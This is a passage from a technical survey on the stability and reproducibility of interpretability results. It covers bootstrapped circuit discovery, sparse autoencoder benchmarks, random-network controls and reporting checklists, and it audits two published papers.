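Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error across bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, test other reasonable ones and vary the strength of the altered input.

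Seven of their own eight combinations fall below 0.8. The exception, GPT-2 small on SVA, has a circuit of one edge. That edge was the same in every bootstrap sample of prompts, but it was not among the 21 edges that a different version of EAP-IG found for this task.

The guideline is also harder for small circuits to meet. A 20-edge circuit still has an index of 0.82 after two of its edges are replaced, but an eight-edge circuit falls to 0.78 after one replacement. Very large circuits score higher by chance, and a circuit that keeps every edge always scores 1. Two random circuits that each contain half of all edges will have an index of about 0.33, compared with about 0.01 if each contains 2 per cent.

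Papers also need to report circuit error alongside stability. With new datasets, the SVA circuits for Llama-3.2-1B reached an index of 0.80 but gave a different answer from the full model on 77 per cent of prompts. The standard deviation of the error is more informative than its CV. For GPT-2 small on paraphrased IOI prompts, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points, but the CV was 0.40 because the average error was only 1 per cent. For Llama-3.2-1B on SVA, the bootstrap standard deviation was larger, at 3.2 points, but the CV was only 0.04 because the average error was 80 per cent.

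### How often each edge is selected

A researcher can report each edge's selection frequency (the share of resampled circuits that contain it) instead of publishing one circuit. This shows differences that the average Jaccard index hides. An average of 0.60 for 20-edge circuits could mean that 15 edges appear every time and the other five keep changing. It could also mean that about 27 edges each appear in three quarters of the circuits. Only the first case supports treating particular edges as certain.

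Méloux and colleagues computed these frequencies for 330 Greater-Than circuits from GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent. They write that seven appeared in more than 80 per cent, but their list shows only four above that level. The most frequent edge, from feedforward block 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5 per cent. Both the data and the settings varied across these circuits, so the frequencies do not show how much each contributed to the variation. Separate frequencies for resampled prompts and for changed settings would be clearer.

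For edge attribution, the bootstrap takes little extra computing time because it requires no further passes through the model. A program can store every edge's score on every prompt, then resample the stored scores and repeat steps 2 and 3. With 100 samples, a frequency near 0.5 is accurate to within about 0.10.

### Selecting edges by their stability

Researchers can also use resampling to choose a circuit's edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores for ten samples of the data. Among edges with non-zero average scores, the score changed sign between samples for 9.1 per cent in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5 per cent in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. Such an edge seems to help performance on the task in one sample and harm it in another.

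They kept an edge only if this interval was entirely above or below a threshold:

*m* ± 1.96 × SD / √*B*

Here *m* and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores over *B* bootstrap samples. Dividing by √*B* makes the interval too narrow, because the standard deviation of bootstrap averages already estimates the standard error. With ten samples, the interval is about a third of the correct width. With enough samples, almost every edge would pass a threshold of zero.

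The filter improved one measure of circuit quality, which rewards good task performance, in all six combinations of model and task in the validation data. A second measure, which compares the circuit's behaviour with the full model's, got worse in four of the six, so consistent scores do not guarantee a more faithful circuit.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and prove a limit on how much a few changed examples can matter. Their program deletes each example with probability *p*, finds a circuit from the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if it is confident that the edge's selection frequency is above a threshold *τ*. The number of added, removed or replaced examples that the guarantee covers is

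*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

With *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95, the formula gives one example. If someone replaces that example, the 60 per cent of subsamples that leave it out stay the same, so an edge's frequency can fall by at most 0.40, from 0.95 to 0.55. The edge would still be in most of the circuits but could fall below the 0.95 threshold. The formula therefore supports a weaker guarantee than the paper's claim that the selected circuit stays the same.

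Covering 59 changes with the same threshold would require deleting 99 per cent of the examples each time, which works only with a large dataset. On GPT-2 small, the method needed 58 per cent fewer edges than EAP-IG for IOI and 75 per cent fewer for Greater-Than, with 100 per cent accuracy in all cases. Anani and colleagues chose the best *p* and *τ* for each task, so the reductions may be smaller with settings chosen in advance.

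*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measures how often each edge is selected across pruning thresholds while keeping the prompt fixed. With nine settings, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Edges that appear at every setting form the core, those that appear in at least half are possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise. The settings must not differ only in strictness, because the core would then be identical to the smallest circuit. These frequencies do not show whether an edge would still be selected with a new sample of prompts.

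### Repeated samples as a baseline

Researchers often compare circuits for two kinds of input, so they need to know how much circuits for the same kind already differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They ran ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models. They generated three new datasets for each of four word-frequency ranges and a mixed control.

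For Pythia-410M, circuits from the same frequency range had an average Jaccard index of 0.446, compared with 0.430 for circuits from different ranges. This difference was statistically reliable but tiny, so the low overlap between ranges is not strong evidence of separate circuits. Across all five models, the average within a range was between 0.385 and 0.795. Keeping only edges that appeared in most of the repeated circuits raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. ACDC cannot reuse stored scores as edge attribution can, and the experiment took about 736 GPU-hours, which limited the number of repeats.

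Some circuits are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated a circuit search on three samples of data for each of four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 3 4B, and found Jaccard indices between 0.8 and 1.0. Three samples are too few to establish a typical spread.

### Testing a circuit after finding it

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for a single fixed circuit. Three of them set a very high standard:

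- **Equivalence.** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

Two circuits hand-built into models passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, the one for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing program documentation passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues still found that the discovered circuits were far from random.

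These tests evaluate a fixed circuit, so they cannot show whether another sample of prompts would have produced a different circuit. A researcher can combine the two approaches by finding a circuit from each bootstrap sample and testing all of the circuits on the same new prompts.

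## What agreement and disagreement between runs show

A one-edge circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 appeared in every bootstrap sample, but a different version of the same search method left that edge out. Repeating a method reveals only the errors that differ between runs, because an error that every run makes doesn't affect the spread of results.

### Shared error and run-to-run error

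The result of run *i* is the sum of three parts:

*y*(*i*) = *θ* + *b* + *e*(*i*)

Here *θ* is the true value, *b* is the error that all runs share, and *e*(*i*) is the error peculiar to that run. If the last part averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*, the typical error of the mean of *m* independent runs (the square root of its expected squared error) is

√(*b*² + *σ*²/*m*)

Averaging over more runs reduces the run-to-run error but leaves the error shared by all runs unchanged. With a shared error of 0.10 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error is 0.112 for one run, 0.102 for the average of five and 0.100 for the average of a hundred.

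The confidence interval narrows as runs are added. With five runs, it typically extends 0.06 either side of a mean that is about 0.10 too high. With a hundred runs, it extends only 0.01 either side, so the extra runs make a wrong answer look more certain. A deterministic method is the extreme case, because *σ* is zero and every run has the full error *b*.

Whether an error is shared depends on what the runs have in common. If all runs use the same probing dataset, any bias in that sample is part of the shared error *b*. If each run uses newly drawn images, that bias becomes part of the run-specific error *e*(*i*), which averaging can reduce. A fault in the method itself stays in *b* no matter how many datasets the researcher draws.

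### A repeatable score that falls during training

In Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks, TPP with 500 features had a coefficient of variation of only 2.8 per cent when he rescored one SAE. He then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. The TPP score fell over that time, so by this measure the least trained SAEs were the best.

This argument assumes that SAEs improve with training, which might not hold for every property. Chanin therefore also used artificial activations, which a program makes by adding up known features. There were 16,384 of these, with correlations and hierarchies meant to resemble those in a language model. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, using five types of SAE at seven levels of sparsity, and measured their true quality in two ways:

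- **Direction score:** the average similarity between the SAE's directions and the true ones, matched one to one.
- **Activity score:** how well each SAE feature is active on the same inputs as its true counterpart.

The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking of the SAEs matches the ranking by these scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Sparse probing is the kind of test that sae-probes runs.

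| Benchmark | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with activity score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, *k* = 4 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| TPP, *N* = 500, on features outside the SAE | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Chanin accepts a benchmark if it tracks either score, so the 0.60 correlation for TPP with 500 features would pass on its own. But the last row uses rarer features that the SAEs had no room to learn. A good benchmark should show no correlation there, but TPP's is at least as strong. TPP scores must therefore depend on something other than how well the SAE represents the features under test.

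SCR with 10 features looks better in the table, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true features scored lower on it than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The metric's correlation with the direction score also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when he varied the artificial data.

Sparse probing did best, but it cannot distinguish good SAEs from very good ones. With 16 features per classifier, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, while the direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

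### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because they deliberately tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, a standard analysis found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

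The paper reports three experiments with probes, simple models trained to predict something from a network's activations. The first two compare BERT, an older language model, with 100 copies that have random weights.

- **Sentiment.** The probe judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Every layer of BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
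- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
- **Geography.** The probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. Here the 100 copies kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and had random weights elsewhere. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, and the last trained layers did clearly better than that.

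A researcher who compared the sentiment probe only with guessing could repeat the experiment many times and keep reaching the wrong conclusion about what BERT had learned. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers. The geography experiment shows that BERT learned something, but most of what the probe used was already in the embeddings.

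Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs in a similar way in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made three random versions of each Pythia model they used, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: one with the original weights from before training, one with new random weights throughout, and one that kept only the trained embeddings. They trained SAEs on each version, had Llama-3.1-70B explain 100 features per SAE, and scored the explanations by fuzzing.

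The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on the smaller models. In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, so that no token kept a consistent vector. Explanations of the resulting features scored close to chance, which shows that the scores depend on some kind of structure.

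The features of the random networks were mostly simple. A feature in one network responded to the word "papers", and a feature in another responded to "small". An explanation that names the word can be correct and deserve its high score, but that does not show that the network learned the concept, because random layers can pass on much of the information about which token came in.

Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained networks from the random ones with another measure, the entropy of the tokens that activate a feature. Entropy is low when one token accounts for most of the activity and high when many tokens share it. It rose in later layers of the trained networks, where some features responded to many different tokens and still had good explanations, but stayed lower in the random networks. They therefore claim only that a high average explanation score is not evidence that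 SAEs learn something from training, and not that SAEs learn nothing from it.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made part of the SAE random. They trained SAEs with about 74,000 features on Gemma-2-2B in four ways:

- **Fully trained:** an ordinary SAE.
- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values.
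- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training can change only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds for one type of SAE. Probing accuracy is the accuracy of classifiers that use a single feature, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing SAE features can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model's output place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language Parisians speak.

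| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The trained SAE's probing accuracy of 0.72 is weak evidence that its features are meaningful, because an SAE with a decoder frozen at random directions reaches 0.69. The frozen decoder's gain over guessing is 87 per cent of the trained SAE's. In a single run, the average explanation score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

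Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. They take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAE on all of them. Across three model layers and two types of SAE, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The comparisons with no significant difference are weak evidence of equal performance, because they used only three seeds.

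The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, and it can learn a good deal. A direction can turn by 37 degrees and still keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value. That turn is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that began at a right angle to it. By comparison, the best of 74,000 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. The fully frozen versions are the stricter test, and they did clearly worse on explained variance and editing.

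### Four causes of disagreement

Neither agreement nor disagreement between runs proves whether an explanation is true. Runs can disagree for at least four reasons, and more data helps with only some of them.

| Cause | With more data | With more runs | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Results converge | The average becomes more precise | A larger sample |
| Poor approximation | Each method settles, possibly on a different wrong answer | The average keeps the shared error | A more accurate method or a more flexible kind of explanation |
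| Several equally good explanations | The alternatives remain | More of the alternatives appear | New kinds of test, or a narrower definition of an explanation |
| Real differences between datasets | The difference becomes clearer | The difference becomes clearer | A separate result for each dataset |

CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "merchandising" with 100 images and "signage" with 10,000 or more. The disagreement seems to come from too little data in the smaller run, and it was no reason to reject "signage".

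Runs can agree even when the approximation is poor. With unlimited points, LIME runs at the same neighbourhood size agree perfectly, but two different sizes can still give different slopes.

The third cause is non-identifiability, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well. Suppose a language model had 100,000 equally useful features and an SAE had room for 16,000. Two SAEs that each picked 16,000 at random would share only 16 per cent of their features, even though every feature in both was real.

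In a single comparison, a real difference between datasets can look the same as variation between samples, so the researcher needs at least two samples from each dataset. The difference is real if samples from the same dataset agree much better than samples from different datasets.

To find out why runs disagree, a researcher can repeat the analysis with four and then sixteen times as much data. If sampling error is the cause, the standard deviation should halve at each step. If the disagreement levels off instead, the researcher can compare how well the rival explanations predict new data. The likely cause is non-identifiability if their predictions are equally good, or a poor approximation if they are all bad. For SAEs, longer training eventually stopped reducing the share of unstable features, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the remaining ones.

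### Two circuits for the same behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of non-identifiability. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *Y* = *A* or *B*

To test a circuit, the researcher sets every component outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still equals *X*. The circuit {*A*} passes, as do {*B*} and {*A*, *B*}. Testing more inputs cannot separate them, because all three give the right output every time. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {*A*, *B*} but leaves {*A*} and {*B*}. The two components are interchangeable, so no general preference for simplicity can decide between them.

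A new kind of test can distinguish these circuits. When *X* is 0 and the researcher sets *A* to 1, the network's output becomes 1. The circuit {*B*} predicts 0 because it leaves out *A*, so this test rules it out. The matching test on *B* rules out {*A*}, and only {*A*, *B*} predicts every result correctly. Without these interventions, the right report would list both circuits and say that either component is enough.

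Large networks also contain components that can substitute for each other. According to the same paper, Méloux and colleagues studied small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many circuits remained after selection for both accuracy and small size. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

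### How much consistency matters

Paulo and Belrose regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations, among possibly several. This is enough for many practical purposes. An engineer who uses an SAE feature to detect spam needs it to work on new messages, whether or not another SAE would contain it. Rejecting every inconsistent feature would also discard good ones, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

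The objection is that researchers often want more than a useful tool. Korznikov and colleagues point out that people label, steer and edit features one at a time, which assumes each feature corresponds to a concept in the model. If a feature depends on the SAE's starting weights, finding it in one run is weak evidence that the model uses that concept as a unit. Researchers also need to compare the SAE's usefulness with a baseline, since an SAE with random directions may do the same job almost as well.

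Song and colleagues want the field to make consistency a priority. One good reason is that a second team can then retrain the SAE and check a claim about a particular feature, which lets researchers build on each other's results. Measuring consistency can also reveal what explanation scores miss. Consistency was low for the untrained GPT-2, even though some explanations scored highly.

However, consistency is easy to produce without any learning. If Korznikov and colleagues had given every frozen decoder the same random directions, the SAEs would have had a perfect PW-MCC of 1. The shared cluster centres in archetypal SAEs had a milder effect of this kind. Ranking methods by consistency alone could also lose rare features, which match less well between runs. Consistency therefore deserves the most weight in claims about what a model contains, provided the runs start independently and the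 SAEs also fit the data. It matters much less for a tool that has passed a fair test on new data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher first states three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what form it may take (a circuit or a linear probe, for example), and how to measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions:

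*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer that *e* predicts)

Here *e* is a candidate explanation and *D* measures the difference between the two answers. If exactly one candidate has the lowest error, different runs should approach it as the data increase. If several candidates tie for the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. This helps settle the dispute over SAEs because researchers can choose different purposes and still have a standard for success for each one. Someone who believes that a network implements one true algorithm also needs such a standard, because they still have to identify that algorithm from the evidence.

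It is difficult to put into practice because nobody can list every set of 16,384 features that reconstructs a model's activations about equally well. A researcher could also choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, and the paper's only safeguard is to disclose the choice. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, so it allows an SAE feature found in a single run as long as nobody presents it as an established fact.

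### Tests that bear on validity

**Random-network controls** show how much of a result a method would find without any learning. The researcher applies the whole method to *R* randomised copies of the network and counts the copies, *c*, that score at least as high as the real one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + *c*) / (*R* + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomized copies reach the real network's score, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under 0.05. Testing a probe this way takes little computing time, but testing SAEs requires a new training run for each copy. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU per run, so 20 copies would take about 240 hours. A few randomized copies still show how large the difference from the real network is, even if they are too few for a *p*-value below 0.05.

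What the comparison tests depends on the copy used. A copy with entirely random weights tests whether training matters at all. A copy that keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the other layers tests whether the later layers add anything. A copy from early in training shows what the network learned after that point.

**Planted ground truth** lets researchers check a method's answer directly. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with 3,200 features on them. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9 per cent of the features.

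When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK SAEs recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so reconstruction alone would not have shown which to trust. But success on artificial data does not guarantee success on real data. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with frozen parts were again competitive with the fully trained one.

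**Interventions on held-out data** test whether an explanation makes correct predictions on prompts not used to find it. The researcher first writes down what should happen when a component changes, then makes the change on those prompts. Making the same change to randomly chosen components gives a baseline, and the editing scores of the frozen SAEs show that this baseline is necessary. A predicted effect may not appear when a component is removed because another component compensates for it. Testing the two together can reveal an effect that separate tests miss.

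Agreement between methods with different sources of error can provide evidence of correctness that repeated runs of one method cannot. Suppose two description methods each label 60 per cent of neurons correctly and spread their mistakes evenly over 100 wrong labels. If their errors are independent, they agree on the right label for 36 per cent of neurons and on a wrong one for only 0.16 per cent, so a label they agree on is correct 99.6 per cent of the time.

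Now suppose a fault in the shared probing images makes both methods give the same wrong label to 20 per cent of neurons. Each is right for 75 per cent of the remaining neurons, so each is still right for 60 per cent overall. They now agree on the right label for 45 per cent of neurons and on a wrong one for about 20 per cent, so a shared label is correct only 69 per cent of the time. CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect both use CLIP and often the same ImageNet photographs, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between either method and a person who tests the neuron on newly collected pictures.

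## Reporting repeated runs and checking a report

Runs that share images or a language model can also share errors, so readers need to know each run's setup before they can interpret agreement between runs.

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| What changed between runs and what stayed fixed | The spread covers only what changed |
| The number of complete runs | A standard deviation from three runs is far less certain than one from ten |
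| How the authors combined the results | The mean, the most common label and the best run can give different answers |
| The quantity after the "±" | It could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half a confidence interval |
| The unit of resampling | Resampling features leaves out variation between training runs |
| Failed, repeated and discarded runs | A method looks more reliable without its failures |
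| The rule for choosing displayed examples | Hand-picked examples can be much better than typical ones |
| Model versions and dates of use | A provider can change a hosted model without renaming it |
| The output of every run | Readers can check the summary or compute another one |

Discarded runs include runs with settings that researchers tried and dropped. Someone who tests eight prompts and publishes results only for the one with the smallest spread should mention the other seven. The simplest fair way to choose which examples to display is to pick them at random before looking at the results.

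### Keeping the output of every run

Describe-and-Dissect uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to propose concepts, and only OpenAI can provide that model. OpenAI has released several dated versions under this name and withdrawn the earliest ones, so readers cannot tell from the name alone whether the version that Bai and colleagues used is still available. Once a version is withdrawn, nobody can repeat that step, even with the original code and seed. If the authors have stored the captions, concepts, pictures and scores, other researchers can still group the labels by a different rule or score the old descriptions on new images.

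The inputs to each call matter as much as the replies. Neuronpedia's fuzzing records, for example, were missing marks that Chen had to reconstruct. A complete record of a call contains the full prompt, the settings, the exact model version, the date and the unedited reply.

### The Minimum Reporting Checklist

Along with their Stability Check, van der Ben and colleagues propose a five-field checklist for papers that score explanations of SAE features. The last column of the table lists details that each field does not require.

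| Field | What to report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and kind of text | The length of each passage |
| Sampling | Number of activating examples and the rule for selecting them | How many features had too few examples, and where the inactive texts came from |
| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | Whether all features shared the same random draw |
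| Explainer | Model name and version | Prompt, temperature and date |
| Stability | The ICC, the top-*k* Jaccard lift or both | What changed between runs |

The gap in the last row is serious because a paper could fill in the field with the ICC across paraphrases or the ICC across draws, and detection scores on Apertus were far more consistent across paraphrases. The type of ICC also matters, because some two-way versions ignore a shift that affects all features equally. Van der Ben and colleagues used a one-way ICC for draws and a two-way ICC for everything else.

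The checklist has no field for the scorer, even though the paper's review of earlier work mentions that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores. Filling in a scorer field might also have exposed a contradiction in the paper's appendix. One passage describes the scorer in the explainer experiment as a different model from the two explainers, while another identifies it as Gemini Flash, one of those explainers. If Gemini Flash did the scoring, its scores may be biased towards its own explanations.

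The paper also does not meet the requirements of its own explainer field. It calls the model "Gemini Flash" and cites a report on Gemini 1.5, which narrows down the version but does not identify it. It otherwise gives more detail than the checklist requires. It prints the prompts in full and identifies the text collections and the published SAEs, though the text and a table give different folders for one of the SAEs.

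### Evidence on current practice

Van der Ben and colleagues announce a survey of how researchers evaluate SAEs, but their appendix summarises earlier findings without counting how many papers report each item, so it cannot show how common the omissions are. It does help identify further items worth reporting, such as whether the explainer also saw texts that do not activate the feature. With such texts included, explanations cover more of the texts that activate the feature but are less specific.

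NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that lack its checklist on reproducibility and related matters. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a sentence or two of justification. Under the instructions, which van der Ben and colleagues reproduce, authors may answer "no" if they give a proper reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. A paper can therefore meet the requirement without reporting any spread, so readers have to look at the answers.

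### One result reported twice

Suppose a paper about an invented method for describing neurons reports its main result like this:

> The method scores 0.78 ± 0.02.

A full report of the same result might read:

> The method ran to completion five times, each time with a new seed, on the same 200 randomly chosen neurons in one layer of one ResNet-50. The network, probing images, prompts and language model stayed the same. Each run's score is its mean AUC over the 200 neurons. The five scores were 0.76, 0.79, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.78, a standard deviation of 0.016 and a 95 per cent *t* interval from 0.76 to 0.80. The method returned no description in 12 of the 1,000 cases, and each of these was given an AUC of 0.5. A sixth run stopped during a server failure, before scoring, and is excluded. The archive contains every prompt, description and score, the language model's version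 and the dates of the calls.

In the short version, "0.02" could be the standard deviation or half the width of the confidence interval, because both round to 0.02 here. It could also come from a bootstrap over neurons in a single run.

| Claim | Short version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| The reported average is 0.78 | Supported | Supported |
| Another run on this network and these images would probably score between 0.73 and 0.83 | Not supported | Supported |
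| The method beats a rival that averaged 0.75 on the same neurons over five equally noisy runs | Not supported | Supported for these neurons |
| Each neuron usually gets the same description | Not supported | Readers can check this in the archive |
| The method works equally well on other networks | Not supported | Not supported |

The range in the second row is wider than the confidence interval because a single new run varies more than the mean of five. Readers can also see from the full version what another experiment would need to change, which for the last claim would be the network.

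### Matching the wording to the evidence

The word "stable" on its own suggests that a result would survive almost any change. With more precise wording, readers can see which changes the authors tested.

| What changed between runs | Wording that fits |
|---|---|
| The seed | "Stable over reruns on this data" |
| The sample of prompts | "Stable across samples of prompts from this template" |
| The model that writes the explanations | "Similar scores with both explainers" |
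| The SAE's training seed | "The feature reappeared in seven of eight retrainings" |
| The model under study | "Present in six of eight language models" |

Counts are especially useful when there are few runs, because readers can see how much evidence there is. A result reported as "88 per cent" instead of "seven of eight" could come from eight retrainings or eight hundred.

### How to audit a report

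A reader can check most papers without running any code:

1. Find the main claim and the numbers that support it.
2. Compare the number of runs in the text, the captions and the appendix.
3. List what changed between runs, and check that the claim goes no further.
4. Find out what the "±" means. If the paper gives the result of each run, recompute the mean and the spread.
5. Compare the numbers in the text with those in the tables.
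6. Look for missing runs, missing items and the rule for choosing examples.
7. For each fault, ask whether the conclusion would survive the less favourable reading.

The last step is to distinguish misprints from errors that change the result. The two papers below have ordinary reporting faults, and they disclose enough for readers to find them.

### Audit of a paper on graph explanations

A graph neural network classifies objects made of nodes and links, such as molecules. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) explains a prediction by searching for a small connected part of the graph that accounts for it. The search is random, so the explanation can change between runs. The paper's main score, fidelity, combines how much the classifier's confidence changes when that part is removed with how well the part alone preserves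 that confidence.

**Number of runs.** The appendix text reports three seeds, but the captions of its three tables report five. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is much less certain than one estimated from five.

**Text and tables.** The standard deviations also differ. They matter for a test of whether fidelity depended on the method's list of familiar patterns, such as chemical groups. Verma and colleagues removed the list and ran the method on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, with explanations of up to 12 links. The method has two versions, VGAE and GNTK, which measure graph similarity differently.

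| | VGAE | GNTK |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fidelity without the list | 0.0016 | 0.0076 |
| Standard deviation between seeds, main text | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| Standard deviation between seeds, appendix table | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Both changes are smaller than one standard deviation whichever row is correct, so the conclusion that the experiment detected no effect still holds. Verma and colleagues add that this does not mean the effect is zero.

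**Comparison with another method.** They count a difference from SubgraphX, an older search method, as real if it exceeds

3 × √(*σ*(new)² + *σ*(old)²)

where the two *σ* are the standard deviations between seeds. They don't list the value for SubgraphX, but a reader can work it out from the limits they give for the smallest explanations on MUTAG. With the appendix's values for the new method, the limit of 0.041 for VGAE implies a standard deviation of about 0.012 for SubgraphX, and the limit of 0.032 for GNTK implies about 0.009. These should be equal, because SubgraphX produces the same explanations in both comparisons. The text and the tables may therefore come from different sets of runs, perhaps one with three seeds and one with five.

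With either value, the GNTK version's lead of 0.041 is large enough, but the VGAE version's lead of 0.031 is too small. The introduction's claim of a lead beyond the seed spread on MUTAG at every size is too strong for the VGAE version at the smallest size. The abstract also lists higher fidelity on PROTEINS, a set of protein graphs, but omits the warning in the results that this lead is only suggestive.

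The repeated runs used the same 20 graphs from each dataset, while the main comparison on MUTAG used about 148. Averaging over more graphs reduces the noise from the search, so the limits are probably stricter than necessary. All runs used one trained classifier per dataset, so the results do not show whether the lead would hold if the classifier were retrained.

Verma and colleagues state that every plotted curve is a single run, that "±" means a standard deviation, and that the spreads from 20 graphs are not error bars for the curves. They also warn that three seeds give only a rough idea of the noise, and provide their code, the trained classifiers and a single setting that controls the seed. Correcting the number of seeds and reporting the spread for SubgraphX would fix most of the problems.

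### Audit of SAEExplainer

In the four-seed experiment by He and colleagues, each seed changed both the training features and the randomness of training, so the standard deviation of 0.99 points cannot show how much each contributed. It is enough to predict how another full training run would score on the same 100 test features. Training several times on one set of features would help separate the two sources of variation.

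**Spread in the main table.** The main table compares SAEExplainer with four other sources of explanations on two layers in each of three language models, but gives no measure of spread. Some of the leads are tiny. On the first Gemma-2-9B layer, SAEExplainer reaches 77.33 per cent on the input score that uses neutral sentences as a comparison, and GPT-5's explanations reach 77.00. All input scores in the table are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 features, so this lead probably comes from a single feature. The lead is also about a fifth of this score's standard deviation across the four seeds, which was 1.73 points.

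The results for the ten-sentence score are stronger, with SAEExplainer scoring highest on all six layers by 2.7 to 9.3 points. In the separate comparison with GPT-5 on Llama-3.1-8B, the bootstrap interval extended almost 4 points either side of the difference. If the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is about as uncertain, the two 2.7-point leads on Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance. Together, the six results support the claim that SAEExplainer is usually better on this score, but they give less support to the claim that it leads on every layer.

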